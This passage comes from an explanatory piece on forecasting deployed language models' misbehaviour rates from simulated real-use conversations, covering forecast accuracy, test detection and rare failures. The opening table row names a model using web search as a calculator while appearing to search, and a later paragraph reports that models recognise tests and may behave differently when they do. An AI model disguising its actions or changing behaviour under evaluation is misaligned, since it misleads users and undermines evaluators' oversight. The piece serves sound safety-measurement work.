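| Using web search as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue was about as accurate overall. The simulation beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

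Williams and colleagues also tried to predict changes using OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. This is the closest comparison here between an average-case test and a deliberately difficult one. Of 13 substantial changes in disallowed content, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of 12 and the difficult prompts 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because no model had produced any extremist content in that test. Without those three cases, the random sample was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7, which is much less decisive. The outcome was also an average rate, which favours a test that measures an average, and the difficult prompts were not chosen by searching for each new model's worst case.

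Language models can also recognize a test, which may change their behaviour. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Therefore, besides being unrepresentative of normal use, difficult artificial prompts may measure how a model behaves when it detects signs of a test.

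### What caused the missed forecasts

The largest error in the table was a factor of 21, for using web search as a calculator. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's. Differences between the two sets of rewritten replies come from changes in the conversations, while differences between GPT-5.4's rewritten and real replies come from the simulation. Changes in the conversations alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. The larger errors came mainly from the simulation, which did not fully reproduce how the model and its tools run in the real product.

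User behaviour still affects the forecasts over longer periods. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those from WildChat by 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll included two more models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in use.

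Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour related to tools and longer tasks as for the other kinds. People now use language models for work that hardly appears in WildChat, where most conversations are short and involve no tools. This is the clearest case of a forecast missing because the inputs had changed. A tail measure computed from the same conversations would have had the same problem, because giving more weight to the worst of them cannot add tasks that none of them contain.

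The method can also miss rare failures. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could expect to reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, which would make their method similar to that of Angell and colleagues.

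A developer could check a forecast of rare failures against real use after release. If the forecast was one failure in ten million replies, 30 million real replies should contain about three. An automatic grader that wrongly flagged one reply in a million would add about 30 false alarms, few enough that people could read every flagged reply.
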